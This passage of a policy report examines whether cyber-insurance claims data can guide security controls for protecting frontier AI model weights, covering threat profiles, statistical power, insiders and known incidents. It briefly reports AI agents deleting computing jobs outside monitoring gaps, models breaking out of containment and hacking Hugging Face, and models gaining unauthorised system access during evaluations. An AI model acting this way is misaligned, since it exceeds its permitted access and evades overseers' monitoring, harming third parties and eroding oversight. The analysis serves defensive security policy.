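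Trout's case is strongest for accidents, but the theft of weights is a crime. He acknowledges that crime is harder for insurers to deal with, because criminals change their tactics and may move to another target when one company improves its defences. A mutual insurer that covered every leading developer would not gain from such a move, because it would pay for the loss at either company.

The delay between theft and harm is a harder problem. Someone might use stolen weights in an attack years later, and investigators might never establish where the model came from. Trout notes that insurers struggle with harms that emerge slowly or have no clear chain of causation. If nobody can trace the damage to the developer, its insurer won't have to pay and has little reason to prevent the theft. A mandate could address this by requiring a fixed payment for the theft itself, whatever the thief later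 does with the weights.

Insurers can also reduce what they pay without reducing harm. Trout cites Schwarcz and Wolff, who found that cyber insurers hire lawyers who hide damaging information. The same practice at AI developers would undermine the reports and audits that new laws require. Trout favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, because it leaves less to argue about in court.

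The insurer would also have little loss data to guide its choice of controls. If the chance of an insured catastrophe across all developers were 2% a year, the insurer would see one about every 50 years. Trout concedes that pricing each company's risk would be difficult, but replies that insurers can require good practices without pricing them precisely, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication (MFA). That example only partly supports him, because insurers got many firms to adopt MFA, but the questionnaire data show that they knew little about its effect on whole firms.

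An AI insurer would therefore have to rely on threat models much like RAND's. Unlike RAND's experts, it could lose money if those models were wrong. It could also inspect every developer and learn from failed attacks. However, Trout expects a mutual insurer to borrow engineers from the AI companies, which have most of the expertise. Those companies would own the insurer and pay for the precautions it required, so it might be reluctant to demand expensive ones.

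Private regulation might also discourage the government from developing its own expertise. Trout replies that private and public regulation can support each other, citing car insurers that lobbied for compulsory airbags. The government has a particular reason to stay involved in protecting model weights, because intelligence agencies know about attacks by states that insurers may never hear of. The government could set minimum controls and let the insurer add to them.

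A mandate should also require the insurer to share its records with the regulator. Otherwise officials could end up like the British government, which promotes Cyber Essentials with an insurer's figure but doesn't hold the claims data needed to check it.

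## Does the evidence carry over to AI developers?

An insurer or regulator choosing controls for AI developers today would have to rely almost entirely on loss data from ordinary firms. Using that data is reasonable where AI developers face similar attackers and losses, but otherwise misleading.

### Different attackers

Most insurance claims follow attacks by criminals who want money quickly. They often pick the easiest victims, so a firm can avoid a claim merely by being harder to break into than others. Suppose criminals attack 100 of 1,000 firms each year, half the firms have a certain control, and the criminals always choose firms without it. The control will appear to prevent every attack. If the other 500 firms then adopt it, the criminals may still attack 100 firms, and the control will help only to the extent that it stops those attacks.

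A state that wants the weights of a leading model may try the least protected of the leading developers, but it has only a few to choose from. Against such a state, a control would therefore lose most of the measured benefit that comes from diverting criminals to other targets. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour warn that effectiveness "should always be measured relative to a specific threat profile".

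The mismatch is smaller for the protections that developers have now. Anthropic designed its current protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of the company's own assessment. These protections don't cover sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown flaws, and Anthropic says no frontier developer's protections do. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that security assessments put both companies at or below RAND's SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates. Insurers' data are therefore most relevant to the attackers that these developers already try to keep out.

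The SL3 rating is itself an expert judgement. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes it to two people familiar with the matter. Anne Neuberger, a former White House official, told the Financial Times that the law should require more of developers, but she was among the experts RAND thanked in 2024, so her agreement with RAND's approach is not an independent check on it.

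States also use ordinary methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used the company's models in operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group sent phishing emails and stole passwords saved in browsers. At a North African government agency, it used stolen VPN credentials to take over the central account server. Ransomware gangs use the same methods to break in, so the controls that stop them should stop some state operations too. But a state may try other methods, such as bribery, after a failed attack, when a gang would usually move on to another firm.

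The biggest gap in the evidence concerns insiders. MFA and patching do little against an employee whose job includes access to the weights, and none of the insurers' studies estimates how much a control reduces theft by staff. The closest evidence is Kwon and Johnson's hospital study, which found no link between attesting to security standards and deliberate breaches by insiders.

### Losses that fall on other people

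An insurance claim records what a policy pays the victim, but most of the harm from stolen weights could fall on people with no connection to the developer. A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it and pays only to run it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

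This can reverse a ranking of controls. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of a ransomware attack that costs it $5 million, and a 1% chance of a weight theft that does $10 billion of damage to the public. A control that halves the chance of ransomware saves the developer an average of $250,000 a year. A control that cuts the chance of theft by a tenth prevents an average of $10 million a year in damage to the public. An insurer that covered only the developer's own losses would prefer the first control, although the second is worth 40 times as much. Trout notes that policies typically exclude catastrophic risks of this kind, so most insurers would not pay for the larger loss.

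The harm from a theft also depends on how far the stolen model is ahead of what anyone can already download. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, reports Anthropic's assessment of GLM-5.3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Zhipu has released. Anthropic says GLM-5.3 is about as good at hacking as its own restricted Mythos models and has weak safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has some interest in reaching that conclusion. If it is right, a criminal who wants a hacking tool gains little by stealing a comparable model.

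Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Securing the weights doesn't prevent this. Blocking distillation could even make theft more likely, because Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as developers close the easier routes, according to ai.rud.is. Even if the past rate of theft were known, it would be a poor guide to the future rate.

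### Too few developers to measure theft

With enough time, researchers could in principle set aside data from ordinary firms and compare thefts at AI developers that have a control with thefts at those that don't. A standard calculation shows how long this would take.

Researchers would count thefts in two groups observed for the same number of developer-years (one developer observed for one year). If the group without the control is expected to have E thefts, the group with it should have r × E, where r is the relative risk. The logarithm of the ratio between the two counts has a variance of roughly

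1/E + 1/(r × E) = (1 + 1/r)/E

To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the true logarithm must lie 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. Solving for E gives

E = 2.8² × (1 + 1/r) / (ln r)²

For a control that halves the theft rate, r is 0.5 and E is 7.84 × 3 / 0.48, or about 49. The study therefore needs about 49 expected thefts without the control and 25 with it.

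Nobody knows the real theft rate. If it were 5% a year, observing 49 thefts would take 980 developer-years in each group, or 196 years with five developers in each. The earlier estimate of 180 years is about a tenth lower because its approximation uses the difference between the two rates instead of their ratio. At Coalition's rate of 1.54%, an insurer would need to follow about 3,200 clients in each group for one year.

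A control that prevents 90% of thefts would take less time to test, but still about 44 years. That figure comes from an exact calculation, because the formula is unreliable with so few thefts. Ranking two useful controls takes more data than showing that one works. Telling a control that prevents 50% of thefts from one that prevents 60% would take more than 14,000 developer-years in each group, so data on weight thefts alone can't rank controls.

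Even these figures assume that developers notice every theft. In SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, two contributors to RAND's framework explain that an intruder can copy weights without altering the originals, so a developer may never learn of the theft. Better monitoring could therefore reduce thefts without lowering the recorded rate. For example, if it halved the annual theft rate from 5% to 2.5% but doubled the share of thefts detected from 40% to 80%, developers with and without it would both record a rate of 2%.

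A record without thefts would also be weak evidence of low risk. If ten developers went five years without a theft, each one's yearly risk could still be as high as 6%, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of no thefts in 50 developer-years. If each of the ten developers had a 6% risk, the chance of at least one theft in any given year would be 46%.

### Which controls carry over

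A control's overall effect on a firm won't carry over to AI developers, because it depends on how attackers usually get in. Its effect on one route of attack is more likely to carry over. In the earlier example, MFA with a few exemptions prevented 79% of account compromises, and therefore about 32% of incidents at ordinary firms. If stolen logins account for only 10% of the risk to a developer's weights, because the main threat is a bribed employee, the same MFA reduces the total risk by about 8%. Estimating that reduction requires a threat model for the 10% as well as field data for the 79%.

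Even the 8% may be too high, since an attacker who fails with a stolen login can try another way in. This is a reason to treat the best-supported controls as a minimum. Without them, an attacker might succeed with little money or skill instead of needing a more expensive method.

| Control | Evidence from ordinary firms | Main gap for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| MFA | Stops most attempts to use stolen passwords | Stolen sessions and insiders |
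| Patching | Goes with fewer incidents | Flaws that have no fix yet |
| Hardening | Goes with fewer incidents | Staff who already have access |
| Monitoring by staff | Probably limits damage | Activity that nobody records |
| Backups | Help victims recover if they work | No protection against copying |
| Outgoing-data limits | No claims data | Copies stored outside the limit |
| Confidential computing | No claims data | Physical attacks on chips |
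| Staff vetting | No claims data | Contractors vetted by someone else |

The large developers already have the first four controls in some form. Anthropic says it uses more than 100 controls to protect its weights. An insurer's comparison of firms with and without MFA is therefore of little use here. Findings about coverage are more useful, such as Marsh McLennan's result that breaches became less likely as EDR covered more of a firm's machines.

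Monitoring coverage at Anthropic varies widely. The company uses AI models to review its internal AI traffic, partly to catch its own agents doing something harmful. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic samples 25% of one kind of high-impact agent activity but only 0.2% of some other traffic in which models use tools. If an agent made 100 harmful requests and Anthropic sampled each independently, the chance of reviewing at least one would be practically 100% at the first rate and 18% at the second. One agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs was outside this monitoring, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. If a questionnaire covered only whether the company monitors its agents, the answer would have been yes, which would not have shown these gaps.

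Backups would help after an accident like that one or after deliberate sabotage, and could keep a service running after a ransomware attack. Their good results in the Dutch data therefore justify requiring them for AI infrastructure that many people depend on, but not as a defence against theft.

Limits on outgoing data have the least field evidence of the main measures. Anthropic describes many of its controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights, as established good practice elsewhere, but calls its limits on outgoing bandwidth more specific to weights. Hardly any of insurers' clients use such limits, so insurers can't have compared firms with and without them.

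Criminals do steal data in large volumes. Anthropic, for example, describes some who took more than a terabyte from a technology provider. A bandwidth limit would slow such a theft only if it covered every route out, and AI developers disclose little about that in their reports. Anthropic includes bandwidth limits in its list of ten notable controls, but in the public version of its risk report it redacts caveats on six of the ten and doesn't identify which six.

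### Closer comparisons: cloud providers, banks and defence

Large cloud companies resemble AI developers more than typical insured businesses do. They employ skilled security staff, hold secrets that states want and run much of the hardware used to train AI models. Two intrusions at Microsoft are particularly relevant because states carried out both.

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group, had guessed the password of an old test account without MFA, then used the account's permissions to read senior executives' email. One of the world's most capable spy groups therefore got into one of the largest technology companies through the same kind of gap that let a ransomware gang into Advanced. Anthropic's evidence about the Russian group that used its models is consistent with public reporting that links that group to Midnight Blizzard.

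In the other case, in 2023, a Chinese group obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge logins to American officials' email accounts. MFA could not stop the group, because the forged logins bypassed it. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how the group had got the key. State Department staff caught the intrusion with an alert they had built on detailed logs, for which the department paid extra. This is direct evidence that monitoring can detect state hackers, though one success doesn't show how often monitoring fails.

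Banks have also faced state thieves, but they can delay a payment or ask for it back, a remedy that AI developers lack. In 2016, North Korean hackers tried to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank. Other banks stopped most of the transfers, and the hackers got about $81 million.

Defence agencies have the most experience with insiders and isolated networks, but the evidence RAND cites from them has no comparison groups. Their classified records may contain better data, and a government could check those records before requiring such measures.

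### Known incidents at AI developers and their suppliers

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. A copy of Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed a leak, which its chief executive blamed on an employee of a customer with early access. The weights seem to have come from people who were allowed to have them, so better MFA or patching at either developer would not have helped, though keeping the weights on the developer's own servers might have.

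In the clearest insider case, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. Prosecutors said he copied text from confidential files into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A limit on uploads designed to stop the theft of terabytes of weights would not stop someone from taking a few thousand pages.

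Outsiders have also broken into AI companies. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where it builds its models. OpenAI had told its staff about the breach but not the public.

Several incidents in 2026 involved suppliers. In April, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Nobody took model weights or customer data. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the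 route had been open for several weeks, so its detection was much worse than its response.

Anthropic also disclosed that it knew little about the roughly 50,000 people on those platforms who had access to its models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable threat actors that Anthropic worries about. Access to the models did not include access to their weights, but a rule that required vetting only for a developer's own employees would not have covered any of these people.

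AI models caused other incidents. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed a security breach. OpenAI later said that two of its models had broken out of containment and hacked Hugging Face (Palmer, 2026, *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*). Anthropic then reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces these to a misconfigured test environment, run by a third party, that gave the models internet access. Insurers' questionnaires about hardening ask whether a firm enforces safe settings on its own computers, so they would probably not reveal a mistake in a supplier's test environment.

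In the reports from 2026, the missing or faulty protections were isolation of test environments, security at vendors and screening of contractors. All three are worth checking, but these cases can't be used to rank them, because they include only failures that somebody noticed and disclosed. Anthropic appears often here because it publishes long reports about its own failures. A developer that looked less carefully or disclosed less would seem safer.

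Like insurers' shares of claims, the cases also lack a denominator, in this case the total number of contractors and employees, so they can't show whether contractors are riskier than employees. The kind of access people have matters as much as the numbers. The contractors could use models but not copy them, while one engineer with access to the weights might do far more damage.

### AI-assisted attackers and older claims data

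Many of the best estimates in this field come from attacks between 2018 and 2023. Attackers now have much better tools, which could make those estimates less useful.

One reason the evidence may not carry over is that some attacks are now much faster. Anthropic describes criminals who went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another attack, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. By comparison, Capita's staff took 58 hours to isolate one infected device. A monitoring team that was fast enough for the attackers of 2023 may be too slow for these attacks, and a seven-day patching target may be much less useful than it was.

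Attackers can also adapt to particular defences. The Russian group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, to modify and rebuild it until it was no longer detected. EDR looks at behaviour as well as known malware, so it won't become useless, but older results may overstate how well it works now. If EDR stops 60% of ordinary attacks and 20% of attacks with rebuilt malware, it stops 58% of all attacks when 5% use rebuilt malware, but only 40% when half do.

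The same changes could make newer insurance claims more relevant to AI developers. Anthropic argues that AI has largely removed the gap in labour and tools between states and individual criminals. If so, ordinary firms are starting to face attacks that once only states could carry out, and insurers are collecting data on which defences work. Thousands of firms would in effect be testing the technical parts of RAND's higher security levels, which a handful of AI developers could not do alone.

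AI may give a gang a state's hacking skills, but not a state's patience or its reasons for wanting a particular model. A gang still gains little by spending years placing an employee at one company when it can extort money from another within a week. Newer claims may therefore give developers more evidence about detecting fast intrusions, but hardly any about planted staff, bribery or attacks on buildings and chips.

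It isn't clear how far the two groups' abilities have converged either. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical. It also sees only attackers who use its own models, while anyone running a model like GLM-5.3 on their own machines can work unobserved. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reports that more than 100 signatories of an open letter warned that hospitals, technology firms and other companies could soon face AI-enabled attacks. The warning is a forecast, and some of the companies behind it sell AI that defenders would use.

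The arguments are compatible, because one is about old claims and the other about new ones. The AI-assisted attackers in Anthropic's cases still used stolen credentials and unpatched systems, so a regulator can sensibly keep the older findings about which routes to close, but not the older time limits. Insurers could measure whether a control's effect has weakened. If a control once halved claims but now prevents only a quarter of them, an insurer with Coalition's claim rate would need about 16,500 clients with the control and as many without it, in both the earlier and the later period, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A few of the largest insurers could do that alone, and smaller ones could pool their records.
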